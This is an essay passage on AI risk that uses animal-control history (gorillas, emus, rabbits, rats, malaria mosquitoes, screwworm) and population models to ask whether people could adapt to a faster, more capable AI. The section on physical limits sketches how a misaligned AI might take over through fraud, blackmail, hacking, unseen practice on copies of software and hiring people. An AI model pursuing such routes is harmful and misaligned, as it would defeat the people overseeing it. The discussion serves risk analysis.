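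In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study the world, so when a disease strikes the colonies they have no idea what to do. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies to kill them. The ants could neither have foreseen this nor understood an explanation. Restricting the humans to safer behaviour makes them less useful. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain an infection. If they may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away but cannot use a fungicide. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer.

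The thought experiment bears on adaptation as well as on alignment, the attempt to make an AI act as its makers wish. A side can respond only to things it can recognise, and the ants cannot recognise an anteater farm. But this is because Conitzer chose so large a gap, and he asks whether people who work on alignment have one that large in mind. A superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still follow its reasoning with effort and help. Conitzer doubts that AI will stop so close to the human level, partly because humans appeared so recently. He finds it more realistic that an AI would become dangerous when it was far ahead of people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but still behind in others.

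### How large a gap is enough

Writers on AI risk have compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, chimpanzees and ants, although these animals are at very different distances from humans. Gorillas, people and future AIs can't be placed on a common scale, because no contest that all three could enter would measure general ability. Even on a test that both gorillas and people could take, the results would vary by skill, as chimpanzees' short-term memory shows.

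Some people reply that the small difference between ape and human brains produced an enormous difference in results, so a small step beyond humans would do so again. Grace answers that the small difference may have included whatever made human communication possible, which AIs would not gain a second time. She also doubts that every task has much headroom, meaning how far performance can rise above the best human level. Like titotal's readers, she gives weather forecasting and noughts and crosses as examples of tasks with little headroom. But she guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall.

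Suppose that adaptation stops helping the weaker side once the capability gap exceeds some threshold. The gorilla case shows that this threshold is no larger than the gap between humans and gorillas, at least for animals that adapt as little as gorillas do. It may be higher for a species with science, armies and written records. If the gap between a future AI and humanity turned out smaller than the gap between humans and gorillas, the gorilla case would not show whether adaptation could help, even for a weaker side that adapts as little as gorillas. One case in which the stronger side won easily cannot locate the threshold more precisely. That requires evidence from contests with smaller gaps or with a weaker side that adapts quickly, and the weaker side has survived some of those.

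## How fast each side adapts: genes, culture and computers

Gorillas pass on new traits over generations of about twenty years. A mining company can open a new pit in their forest within a year, and a poacher can buy a better rifle in a day. On one reading of the gorilla comparison, gorillas lose mainly because humans change so much faster, and intelligence matters mostly because it lets humans change quickly.

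*Limits to Learning*, an online essay about AI, distinguishes three ways of adapting. Natural selection changes a species through many births and deaths. An individual animal learns much faster, by trial and error, but what it learns is lost when it dies. Cumulative culture preserves what individuals learn by passing it on. Gorillas lack cumulative culture, so they depend on natural selection and what each animal learns for itself.

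A simple calculation shows how much relative speed matters. Suppose the stronger side takes a time A to come up with a new attack once the old one has stopped working, and the weaker side takes a time D to find a defence. Each attack does damage for a time D, and each defence then holds for a time A. The weaker side is therefore safe for this share of the time:

A / (A + D)

If both sides need a year, the weaker side is safe half the time. If a new attack takes ten years and a defence takes a thousand, the weaker side is safe only 1% of the time, even though all its defences work. Speed also mattered in the handicap matches against Leela, where longer games gained the human players hundreds of Elo points.

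The calculation leaves out that the weaker side has to survive until its defence is ready. Biologists have a mathematical model of that race.

### The evolutionary rescue model

Evolutionary rescue is the survival of a shrinking population because a resistant type spreads before the population dies out. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, worked out how likely this is after a sudden change for the worse, such as the arrival of a new disease. Ordinary individuals can no longer replace themselves, so their number falls by a fraction r each generation. A rare mutation produces a resistant type, whose number grows by a fraction s each generation. If N is the size of the population at the start and u is the chance that a newborn carries the mutation, the probability of rescue by a new mutation is

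P ≈ 1 − exp(−2·N·u·s/r)

The population has N members in the first generation, N(1 − r) in the next, and so on, for a total of N/r individuals before it dies out. On average, N·u/r of them carry the mutation. Most new mutations disappear because their first few carriers happen to die without offspring. The chance that a mutation escapes this is about 2s, so the expected number of successful mutations is 2·N·u·s/r. The exponential term is the probability that no mutation succeeds.

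If the mutation rate is one in a million and s and r are both 0.1, a population of 1,000 will have about 10,000 members in total before it dies out. The chance that at least one of them carries the mutation is about 1%. If one does, the mutation has a 20% chance of spreading, so the probability of rescue is about 0.2%.

| Population at the start | Probability of rescue |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
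| 10,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 86% |
| 10 million | practically 100% |

Faster decline also makes rescue less likely. In one of Orr and Unckless's examples, a population of 10,000 has a 3.9% chance of rescue if it shrinks by 1% per generation, but only a 1% chance if it shrinks by 2%. Faster decline leaves fewer individuals in whom the mutation could appear, and it slows the growth of the resistant type, which has to overcome the same threat.

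The formula does not include intelligence. Orr and Unckless point out that, all else being equal, Florida panthers are far less likely to survive a sudden change than a species of fruit fly, because there are so many more flies. Flies also breed faster. If a threat shrinks a population by 1% a year, the loss per generation is 18% for a species with twenty-year generations but only 0.04% for one with two-week generations.

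Gorillas do badly on both counts. The 77% fall in Grauer's gorillas took about one gorilla generation. At that rate, the 16,900 gorillas alive in 1994 and all their descendants would total fewer than 22,000 by the time the population died out. Gorillas carry two copies of most genes, so at a mutation rate of one in a million per copy, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them carried a particular new mutation. A single mutation also seems unlikely to protect a gorilla from rifles and mines.

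A population is much more likely to survive if some of its members are already resistant. Orr and Unckless (2014) found in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* that existing resistance is more likely than a new mutation to save a population if more than u/r of its members are resistant at the start. In the example above, that is one individual in 100,000. A population of 1,000 with a single resistant member has about an 18% chance of rescue, compared with 0.2% if it has to wait for a mutation.

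*Surviving environmental change* uses much the same model and finds that a larger population does not always help. If resistance was slightly harmful before the change, natural selection will have kept it rare in a large population, but it may have become common by chance in a small one.

The threat in the model stays the same while the population adapts to it, as a poison or a change in climate might, but human hunters can switch methods when the old ones stop working. Orr and Unckless's 2014 paper allows a rough estimate of how much damage a second threat could do. If a population of 10,000 starts with a few resistant members, with s and r still at 0.1, and it survives, it will typically shrink for about 38 generations to a low of around 450 before it recovers. An opponent who introduced a new threat at that low point would face a population less than a twentieth of its original size, with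 a correspondingly smaller chance of producing the next mutation it needs. The hunter's intelligence therefore matters even though the prey's may not matter in the model, because a hunter who keeps changing the threat can make each rescue less likely than the last.

### Large mammals in Africa, Australia and the Americas

If the relative speed of adaptation matters, then as modern humans spread around the world, animals that had evolved beside humans should have survived better than those that met skilled hunters for the first time.

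The pattern broadly fits. According to Our World in Data, Africa lost 21% of its large mammals (heavier than 44 kg) between 52,000 and 9,000 BCE, and Eurasia lost 35%. North America lost about 80% of its large-animal genera (groups of closely related species). *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) describes the losses in Australasia as near-total. Paul Martin proposed in the 1960s that hunters had caused these extinctions, an idea he called "overkill". He thought the American animals were easy targets because they had never learned to fear people.

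The hunters were equally human everywhere, so a difference in their intelligence is unlikely to explain why African animals did better. African prey had lived alongside human ancestors for more than two million years while hunting methods improved slowly, which gave natural selection time to favour wariness. Animals in Australia and the Americas faced all of those improvements at once.

The largest animals were the most likely to die out. Svenning and colleagues report that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more survived, while very few species between 1 and 9 kg died out. Nautilus attributes the losses among the largest species to their long pregnancies and slow growth to maturity, which kept them from replacing the animals that hunters killed. Even light hunting could have been enough. If a population can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill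 6%, it shrinks by about 1% a year. At that rate, 10,000 animals would fall to about ten in 700 years. The population would take about 70 years to halve, so a hunter might hardly notice the decline in his lifetime.

Not everyone accepts that humans caused the extinctions. The climate was changing rapidly at the end of the last ice age, around the time people were spreading through the Americas. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* found that pattern in North America. Svenning and colleagues, however, find little support for climate as a major cause. They argue that the extinctions happened at widely different times in different regions, affected every type of habitat from the Arctic to the tropics, and largely spared small animals and plants. They know of no comparable loss of large animals in at least 30 million years, despite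 many changes of climate.

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that opinion on the cause of the extinctions remains deeply divided. It cites a 2018 survey in which ecologists mostly blamed humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists mostly considered the question unresolved. *Destructive by nature* notes that archaeologists have found few sites with remains of the extinct animals, and that two elaborate modelling studies reached opposite conclusions.

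The differences in size and timing make a purely climatic explanation hard to believe. But even if humans caused the extinctions, African animals didn't necessarily survive by adapting. Svenning and colleagues mention emerging evidence that earlier human species had already begun to cause extinctions. Africa may have lost its most vulnerable animals long before the period these figures cover, leaving mainly species that had been hard to hunt from the start. Africa's smaller losses would then result from those earlier extinctions, and only partly from adaptation.

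### Gorongosa's tuskless elephants

The elephants of Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique are a better test, because researchers could watch them change. During the civil war of 1977 to 1992, armies on both sides killed elephants for their ivory. The herd fell from 2,542 in 1972 to 242 in 2000. *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) uses old video footage and recent sightings to compare the females before and after the war. The share without tusks rose from 18.5% to 50.9%.

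Chance could have raised the share of tuskless females in such a small group of survivors, so Campbell-Staton and colleagues simulated the same decline assuming that tusks made no difference to survival. They almost never got a result like the real one. They estimated that a tuskless female was about five times as likely to survive as one with tusks. The herd did not have to wait for a mutation because tuskless females were already common, at a share far above the one in 100,000 at which existing resistance becomes more important than new mutations in the example above.

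Among females born after the war, 33% had no tusks, so part of the change had passed to the next generation. Family patterns suggest that a tuskless mother carries one copy of a gene on the X chromosome that prevents tusks in daughters who inherit it and kills sons who do. About half of her daughters should then be tuskless, and about two-thirds of her surviving calves should be female, close to the observed 65.7%. If 51% of mothers were tuskless, about a quarter of all daughters should be too. The observed 33% was higher, but with only 91 females in the sample, the difference may be chance.

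Tusklessness saved many elephants, but it probably could not have saved the herd. No tuskless male has been recorded in Gorongosa, so if poachers had kept killing every animal with tusks, the females would eventually have had no mates. The herd stopped shrinking after the war ended. The adaptation also worked only against poachers who wanted ivory, since hunters looking for meat would have had no reason to spare a tuskless elephant.

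Tuskless elephants are a rare case in which the weaker side adapted successfully without understanding the threat or becoming better at fighting. The tuskless females were safer because killing them was no longer worth the trouble. This kind of adaptation could help against an opponent who wants something the weaker side can do without, but not against a misaligned AI that wanted the land and electricity people need to live.

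### Machines that think faster

Humans adapt far faster than elephants, but some people worried about AI think machines will be faster than humans by an even larger factor. The AI researcher Andrew Critch found that when he described how AI could destroy humanity, people would think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. He now often begins with speed. He says transistors can switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells can fire, so digital minds might eventually think 10 million times faster than people, and humans would look as still to them as plants or rocks.

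Critch illustrates the difference in speed with a slow-motion video, filmed from a train entering a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He estimates that the video is slowed about 100 times, though one viewer calculated from the frame rate that it was closer to 26. At 10 million times human speed, one second would feel like almost four months.

The figure of 10 million compares individual components, not whole minds. A brain has tens of billions of cells working in parallel, and reproducing what one cell does takes many transistor operations. Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 operations for each time a brain cell fires, which reduces the advantage to 10,000. That allowance is itself a guess, because nobody knows exactly which of the brain's operations matter for thinking. Computers also produce heat, which limits how much of a large system can run at full speed. One critic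 of the 10 million figure thought a hundredfold advantage was entirely plausible and that most of the argument would still hold. That seems fair, since a machine a hundred times faster can do more than three months of thinking in one day.

### How much physical steps slow things down

A more serious objection is that changing the world takes more than thinking. This also applies to Ngo's sped-up scientists. An AI that controlled a drone could choose targets much sooner than a human pilot, but the drone would not fly any faster. Moving it at 100 times its normal speed would take about 10,000 times the energy, even without air resistance, and would probably tear it apart. Experiments, factories and human assistants would not speed up to match the AI's thinking either.

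A rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. Suppose that physical steps take up a fraction f of the time a project needs, and that an AI does all the rest k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

| Share of time in physical steps | Thinking 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
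| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If physical steps take up even a tenth of a project's time, faster thinking can speed it up at most tenfold. The difference between a hundredfold and a 10-million-fold advantage in thinking speed then hardly matters, so arguments about how fast transistors are compared with brain cells are irrelevant to most projects. The possible speedup depends mainly on the physical share, which is almost zero in pure mathematics and large in a clinical trial, where doctors may have to follow patients for years.

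The share can also change. A faster thinker could plan experiments more carefully, run many of them at once, or replace some with simulations. If better planning halved the physical work, the limit in the 10% row would rise from ten to twenty. Some steps can't be shortened this way, because running experiments in a second laboratory does not make the cells in the first grow faster.

*Limits to Learning* takes the objection further. Go programs overtook centuries of human experience in days because they could generate unlimited practice games. The essay argues that the real world offers no such supply of data, so an AI would have to learn to take over the world by trying and failing, and people would notice the failures. It adds that more thinking can't replace new data, just as physicists need experiments costing billions to learn anything new. The essay still warns that large groups of AIs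 running part of the economy could build up a culture of their own that humans would come to depend on.

This is a good argument against a single machine that works out a plan in secret and succeeds at the first attempt, but it is weaker against an AI that uses methods people have already tested. Fraud, blackmail and hacking are well documented, so an AI trained on human writing would start with much of that experience. It could also practise on its own copies of common software without anyone seeing it fail. Each person it dealt with would still speak and act at human speed, but it could hold thousands of conversations at once and pay people to do physical work.

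Humans also face physical limits, since they have to manufacture vaccines and repair power stations. They have to agree on what to do, too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up change so much that institutions will have to respond far faster than they were designed to, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Critics point out that factories limit how fast an AI can act, but a fair comparison also has to count the time a parliament takes to pass a law.

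Suppose a new attack would take a human team a month to plan and a month to build. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the planning in about 43 minutes but still needs the month to build. If humans take a year to respond to each attack, they are safe about 8% of the time under the formula A/(A + D), where A is the time needed to develop an attack and D is the time needed to respond. If they respond in a month, they are safe half the time. But if the attack is only software, the AI has nothing to build and needs just the 43 minutes. Humans who respond in a month would then be safe only about 0.1% of the time.

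## Rats, rabbits, emus and mosquitoes: animals that survive human control

Although humans adapt much faster than other animals, they have spent decades trying to get rid of rats, rabbits and mosquitoes, and all three are still abundant. Sceptics about AI risk use such animals to argue that a large capability gap does not guarantee that the stronger side gets its way.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the best-known version of this argument in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb. He starts with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who knows a lot about cats but can't get his own into a carrier if it doesn't want to go. Cegłowski thinks Hawking's disability makes the comparison fair, because an AI would also begin without a body and would have to talk people into doing what it wants. He adds that a much more intelligent mind might be no better at thinking like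 a human than humans are at thinking like a cat. Albert Einstein could have picked the cat up, but he would have been relying on force, and the cat could do pretty well in a fight. Cegłowski's last example is a group of humans with modern technology. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus that were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered and, as he puts it, won the war.

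*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, points out that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier. Einstein could train the cat with rewards if he had enough time. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they respond to words and to money. The reply says of emus that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. People could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat if they weren't worried about the side effects.

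The reply is convincing about the cats, because an owner who fails on Monday can try a towel or a sedative on Tuesday, and most cats do get to the vet. Cegłowski's doubt about whether an AI could think like a human has more force, although AI developers train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing and nobody has anything similar from cats. The claim about repeated encounters is harder to judge in the abstract. A reader commenting on a book review in the online magazine The Argument gave the example of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria. The reader wrote that humans would love to see it extinct and are nowhere close, so some gaps in intelligence matter a great deal while others just as large do not. The long record of pest control can be used to test both sides.

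### The Emu War

Despite its name, the Emu War was a small operation. On 2 November 1932 Major G.P.W. Meredith arrived in the Campion district of Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus had moved in, with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. Australian Geographic's *Looking back* reports that the men fired roughly 2,500 rounds in the first week and killed between 50 and 200 birds. One gun jammed during an ambush at a dam. Cegłowski's motorised units were a single failed attempt to mount a gun on a truck, which couldn't keep up with the emus and gave too rough a ride for the gunner to fire.

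The government withdrew the soldiers on 8 November and sent them back a few days later. By early December they were killing about 100 emus a week. Meredith's final report claimed 986 confirmed kills with 9,860 rounds, and another 2,500 birds that had died of their wounds. *The bizarre story of when Australia went to war with emus* (Toy, 2024) puts the total at about 2,500. The confirmed kills were 5% of the 20,000 birds, and Meredith's two figures together were only 17%. The government may not have expected much more. Scientific American's *The Great Emu War* cites the historian Murray Johnson's suggestion that the operation could have been propaganda to show support for the farmers, many of whom were struggling war veterans.

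It is doubtful that the emus adapted. According to *Emu*, a fact sheet from the state's conservation department (DBCA), emus normally live alone or in small family groups. They form large flocks when the rain fails after their numbers have grown quickly, or when a fence blocks their way. A flock that splits up under fire is returning to its usual way of life. Army observers thought each group had posted a lookout, but they had been watching for only four days.

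After the army left, farmers kept shooting emus for a bounty, claiming 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Manawatu Standard's *Concern in Western Australia* (1935) reported in September that thousands of emus were invading again and that people were asking for machine guns. Hunters killed about 284,700 more between 1945 and 1960, according to Australian Geographic, which is almost as many each year as the whole flock of 1932. Australian Geographic calls the bounty the most effective measure, while Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops* says it had little impact on the population. They could both be right if shooting saved some crops but breeding soon replaced the birds. DBCA says that shooting reduces numbers only temporarily, and that emus breed very successfully when food is abundant. Whitehouse (1976), in *Bounty systems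 in vermin control*, considered bounties counter-productive for pest control in general.

Fences worked better against emus. Workers built the first ones between 1902 and 1907 to keep out rabbits, according to *State Barrier Fence*, a page from the state's agriculture department, DPIRD. Bradby (2014) notes that rabbits got past the first fence before it was finished. But emus can't burrow, and the fences turned out to be useful against them. Sexton writes that the greatest emu migration of recent times reached the edge of the farmland in the winter of 1976, and the fences held back an estimated 50,000 birds. Some emus still break through.

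More than 600,000 wild emus live in Australia today, by Toy's count. But Australians were never trying to exterminate them. Western Australian law treats the emu as both a farm pest and a protected native species, so a landowner normally needs a licence to shoot one. The farmers wanted land for wheat, and the emus lost most of it to them. DBCA says emus are now greatly reduced in number where the wheat is grown.

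### Rabbits and two viruses

Rabbits are a better example for the sceptics because Australians actually wanted to get rid of them. The settler Thomas Austin released about two dozen in Victoria in 1859, and by 1950 there were perhaps 600 million. Shooting, poison and fences had all failed, so that year government scientists released the myxoma virus, which is mild in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but causes a deadly disease, myxomatosis, in European rabbits. Mosquitoes spread it across the country. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, and within two years the population had fallen to around 100 million.

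Then the virus became less deadly. Mosquitoes pick it up from sores on a sick rabbit's skin, so a strain that kills in ten days has much less time to spread than one that leaves the rabbit alive for three or four weeks. Within a few years the most common strains killed between 70% and 95% of infected rabbits. Natural selection had changed the virus the scientists released, and at that stage the change helped the rabbits.

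The rabbits evolved too. Researchers at Lake Urana in New South Wales collected rabbits that had not yet caught the disease and infected them with a standard strain. At first 90% died, but after the local population had been through seven epidemics, only 25% did. Resistance had spread in less than a decade, as the evolutionary rescue model predicts for a large, fast-breeding population. The virus kept evolving, and by the 1990s some wild strains were again extremely deadly to laboratory rabbits with no inherited resistance.

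The second major attack came in 1995, 45 years after the first, when a calicivirus that scientists were testing on an island off South Australia escaped to the mainland, probably on insects. The virus kills rabbits within a few days, and it killed more than 90% of them in some dry regions. It was much less effective in cooler, wetter areas, partly because a harmless related virus had already given rabbits there some immunity. Rabbits again developed resistance. Another strain reached Australia in 2015 without an official release, and the government released a different one in 2017. A common estimate is that about 200 million rabbits remain.

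Both the sceptics and MIRI can cite this case. Rabbits have survived everything that a rich country's scientists released on purpose, but there are perhaps a third as many as in 1950. They got most of the benefit of adapting because the viruses came so far apart. If a new virus had arrived every two or three years, each would have hit a population still recovering from the last, and resistance would have had little time to spread.

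### Rats, coyotes and the limits on killing them

Rats are cautious about new food and avoid any food that made them ill soon after they ate it, which makes fast poisons inefficient. Warfarin, which came into use around 1950, gets around this defence. It blocks an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and the rat bleeds to death several days after eating the bait. The delay is too long for the rat to connect its illness with the bait, so its learning doesn't protect it.

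Some rats evolved resistance to warfarin. In 1958 researchers found rats on a Scottish farm that survived it, and resistant populations later turned up in many countries. Warfarin is less effective at blocking these rats' altered form of the enzyme. In the 1970s chemists developed stronger poisons that attack the same enzyme and stay in the body much longer. Some rats resist one or two of these as well, but the strongest, brodifacoum, still kills nearly all of them. It also kills owls, foxes and dogs that eat poisoned rats, so many governments restrict its use outdoors. Rats survive in cities partly because people live there too and won't accept the methods that would kill every rat.

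The Canadian province of Alberta has used a persistent campaign to prevent rats from establishing a population. Rats reached its eastern border around 1950, and the government set up a control zone about 600 km long and 29 km wide, where inspectors still check farms and destroy any rats they find. Geography helped, because mountains to the west, cold to the north and few people to the south meant that rats could spread in easily only from the east.

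Coyotes, small relatives of the wolf, have survived deliberate killing even better than rats have. Government hunters in the United States used much the same guns, traps and poisons on wolves and coyotes. By the middle of the twentieth century almost no wolves were left outside Alaska and northern Minnesota, while coyotes were spreading from the western plains towards the Atlantic. Coyotes now live in every state except Hawaii, even though federal agents still kill roughly 60,000 a year and private hunters kill many more.

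A short calculation explains much of the difference. Suppose that a population would multiply by λ each year if nobody hunted it, and that hunters kill a fraction h. The population holds steady if (1 − h)·λ = 1, so the largest fraction it can lose each year is

h = 1 − 1/λ

A slow breeder that grows by 5% a year can withstand the loss of just under 5% a year. In a 1975 computer model, coyotes could withstand the loss of 70% a year, which requires the survivors to more than triple their number. When there are fewer coyotes, more of the females breed, litters are larger and more pups survive. At 75% a year the model's coyotes died out, but only after about 50 years. Hunters rarely kill close to that share of the coyotes in a real valley, and young coyotes from the next valley soon move in.

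Humans also helped coyotes by killing the wolves that competed with them. In 1972 President Richard Nixon banned predator poisons on federal land because they were also killing eagles and other wildlife.

### Malaria mosquitoes and gene drives

In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT. It succeeded in dozens of countries, but its planners left out most of tropical Africa as too difficult. In Sri Lanka, cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then cut back the spraying, and by 1969 there were over half a million cases. DDT-resistant mosquitoes had already appeared in Greece in 1951, and resistance later made it harder to repeat the early successes. The WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969.

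Since 2000, bed nets treated with another group of insecticides, the pyrethroids, have prevented hundreds of millions of malaria cases. Mosquitoes in most countries that test for it now show resistance to pyrethroids as well. Manufacturers have responded by adding a second ingredient, and trials have found that some of the new nets protect children considerably better. Both people and mosquitoes keep adapting, and malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

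MIRI's reply is more optimistic about genetics. A footnote says that people had recently become able to release modified mosquitoes that could drive a species to extinction, using a gene that makes males father only sons. The claim was premature in 2017, since a team in London first wiped out a caged population of *Anopheles gambiae* in 2018 and in 2020 reported a version that produces mostly males.

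Both rely on a gene drive, which is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner. An ordinary gene passes to half of an animal's offspring, and a gene drive to nearly all of them. Suppose that a fraction q of the eggs and sperm in a population carry a perfect drive. A mosquito lacks the drive only if both the egg and the sperm it came from lacked it, and every mosquito that has the drive passes it on. In the next generation the fraction is therefore

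1 − (1 − q)²

While a gene drive is rare, its frequency roughly doubles in each generation. A drive that starts in one egg or sperm cell in 1,000 reaches 64% of them after ten generations, which takes about a year or less in warm places. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at 0.1%. The calculation ignores any harm that the drive does to its carriers.

Mosquitoes could adapt to a gene drive if a mutation changed the stretch of DNA that the drive cuts. Earlier designs failed in cages for this reason. The London team chose a target in a gene called *doublesex*, where almost any change leaves females sterile, so a mutation that blocks the drive usually doesn't help its carriers. No resistance spread in the 2018 cages. Here the stronger side anticipated the defence and planned around it, though a few hundred mosquitoes in a cage offer far fewer chances for a useful mutation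 than billions in the wild.

By the end of 2025, nobody had released a gene drive into the wild. That August, the government of Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research project that had just released, as a preparatory step, modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive. Objections to releasing an organism that would cross borders and that nobody could recall have delayed gene drives at least as much as technical problems have.

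### Where humans won

Conservationists have tried more than 1,500 times to remove rats, goats and other introduced animals from islands, and nearly 90% of the attempts succeeded. The largest rat eradication took place on South Georgia in the South Atlantic, where rats brought by seal hunters and whalers were eating seabird chicks. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread about 300 tonnes of brodifacoum bait over roughly 1,000 square kilometres. Glaciers divided the rats into separate populations, so the team could clear one area without rats returning from the next. A search with trained dogs in 2018 found no rats.

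Australian authorities eradicated the rabbits on Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica. They used calicivirus first and then poisoned bait. About a dozen rabbits survived, and hunters with dogs spent months tracking them down because a single pair could have restarted the population. The authorities declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice in 2014.

Human control did once eliminate an invading malaria mosquito. *Anopheles arabiensis*, a close relative of *Anopheles gambiae*, reached Brazil from West Africa around 1930, and in 1938 it caused an epidemic that killed thousands. The government and the Rockefeller Foundation sent several thousand workers to poison pools of standing water and spray houses. By the end of 1940 the mosquito was gone from Brazil, although DDT was not yet available.

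Smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year when the WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus lived only in humans, almost every case was visible, and one vaccine worked against all strains. Health workers could therefore stop its spread by finding each patient and vaccinating the people nearby. The campaign cost about $300 million. Health agencies have tried to eradicate several other human diseases, but none has been eradicated.

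The passenger pigeon died out without any such campaign against it. North America probably had three billion or more in the early nineteenth century, in flocks that could take hours to pass overhead. Hunters learned by telegraph where the birds were nesting, killed them for meat and shipped them to the cities by rail, while farmers cleared the forests where they fed. A female usually laid one egg at a time. Nesting in enormous colonies had protected the birds from hawks and foxes, which could eat only so many, but it made them easy to find for hunters, who could kill and ship far more. The last one died in a zoo in Cincinnati in 1914.

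### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, where the maggots eat the flesh. American scientists beat it by releasing sterile males. Texas Public Radio's *Here's where things stand with New World screwworm in Texas* (2026) explains that females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. The entomologist Edward Knipling worked out why this method gets easier as the wild population shrinks. Suppose there are a million wild males, the population would grow fivefold per generation if left alone, and planes release nine million sterile males each generation.

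| Generation | Wild males | Matings with fertile males |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 132,000 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 9,500 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50 | practically none |

Releasing the same number of sterile flies fails if the campaign starts too late. With three million wild males, a quarter of matings are fertile, and fivefold growth raises that to 3.75 million. At this growth rate, the planes have to release more than four sterile males for every wild one to shrink the population.

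According to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026), the method eradicated the fly from the United States in 1966. The fly returned for a time, and Texas and its neighbours had about 95,000 cases in 1972. Some entomologists suspected that wild females had begun to avoid the factory-bred males, while others blamed the weather or weak factory flies. The campaign recovered and continued through Mexico and Central America, and releases in Panama then kept the fly from moving north again.

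In 2023 cases surged in Panama, and the fly began to spread north. In August 2025 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would build a plant in Texas to produce up to 300 million sterile flies a week (USDA, 2025). On 27 December a calf in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas, about 197 miles from the border, had the disease. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, said that the northward spread had been halted and that the case looked likely to be "a one-off, for now" (Texas Department of Agriculture, *Commissioner Miller Calls for Vigilance After Latest New World Screwworm Detection*). Texas found its first case in June 2026, when planes were releasing about 4 million sterile flies a week near the border.

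Screwworms caused only four new infestations in August and three in September, then 36 in October and 104 by 29 November. In Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026), the entomologist Sonja Swiger attributes the quiet summer to heat too intense for the flies. By the end of November the fly had spread across parts of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The plants in Panama and Mexico together make about 200 million sterile flies a week, which is no longer enough for the area. The Texas plant should open in April 2027, and one regional animal health official hopes for an adequate supply by late that year.

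These reports show no sign that the fly has adapted to sterile males. KEDT lists causes of the spread identified by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, including more movement of animals, illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance. Brooke Rollins, the US agriculture secretary, says in Texas Public Radio's *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026) that the fly usually travels long distances because people move animals. Humans knew how to beat the fly and had done it before, but they let their defences lapse. MIRI is right that humans accumulate knowledge over repeated encounters, but people don't reliably keep paying to use it.

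### Why some species survive and others do not

Several species appear on both lists, which allows a comparison in which the animals' abilities and human intelligence are roughly constant.

| Animal | Where it survived | Where humans removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Emu | Mainland Australia | Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, in the 1800s |
| Rabbit | Mainland Australia | Macquarie Island |
| Rat | Cities and farms almost everywhere | South Georgia, Alberta's border zone |
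| African malaria mosquitoes | Tropical Africa | Brazil |

Refuges matter more in these pairs than any difference in how well the animals adapted. The places in the right-hand column are small or cut off, so few or no animals could come in from outside after the campaign had killed the last one. Mainland emus can walk hundreds of kilometres to get away from people with guns, but Tasmania's emus could not leave the island, and settlers probably killed them off within decades without any army.

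Breeding rate matters for similar reasons. Passenger pigeons were far more numerous than coyotes have ever been, but they couldn't replace their losses as quickly. Rats, rabbits and mosquitoes breed fast enough to recover from a campaign that kills most of them, and each recovery gives resistant individuals a chance to spread. Smallpox also spread fast, but it died out once it had no one left to infect.

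Money also explains part of the pattern. The South Georgia project cost about £10 million, or roughly £10,000 per square kilometre. At that price, treating all of Australia would cost about £77 billion, or A$150 billion. Rabbits cost Australian farmers something like A$200 million a year, so recovering the money would take about 750 years. Australia could afford the project, which would cost roughly a twentieth of one year's national income. But the bait would also kill enormous numbers of native animals, and nobody knows whether it would reach every rabbit in so large a country. Australians therefore keep rabbit numbers down instead of trying to eradicate them.

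### Using the evidence about AI

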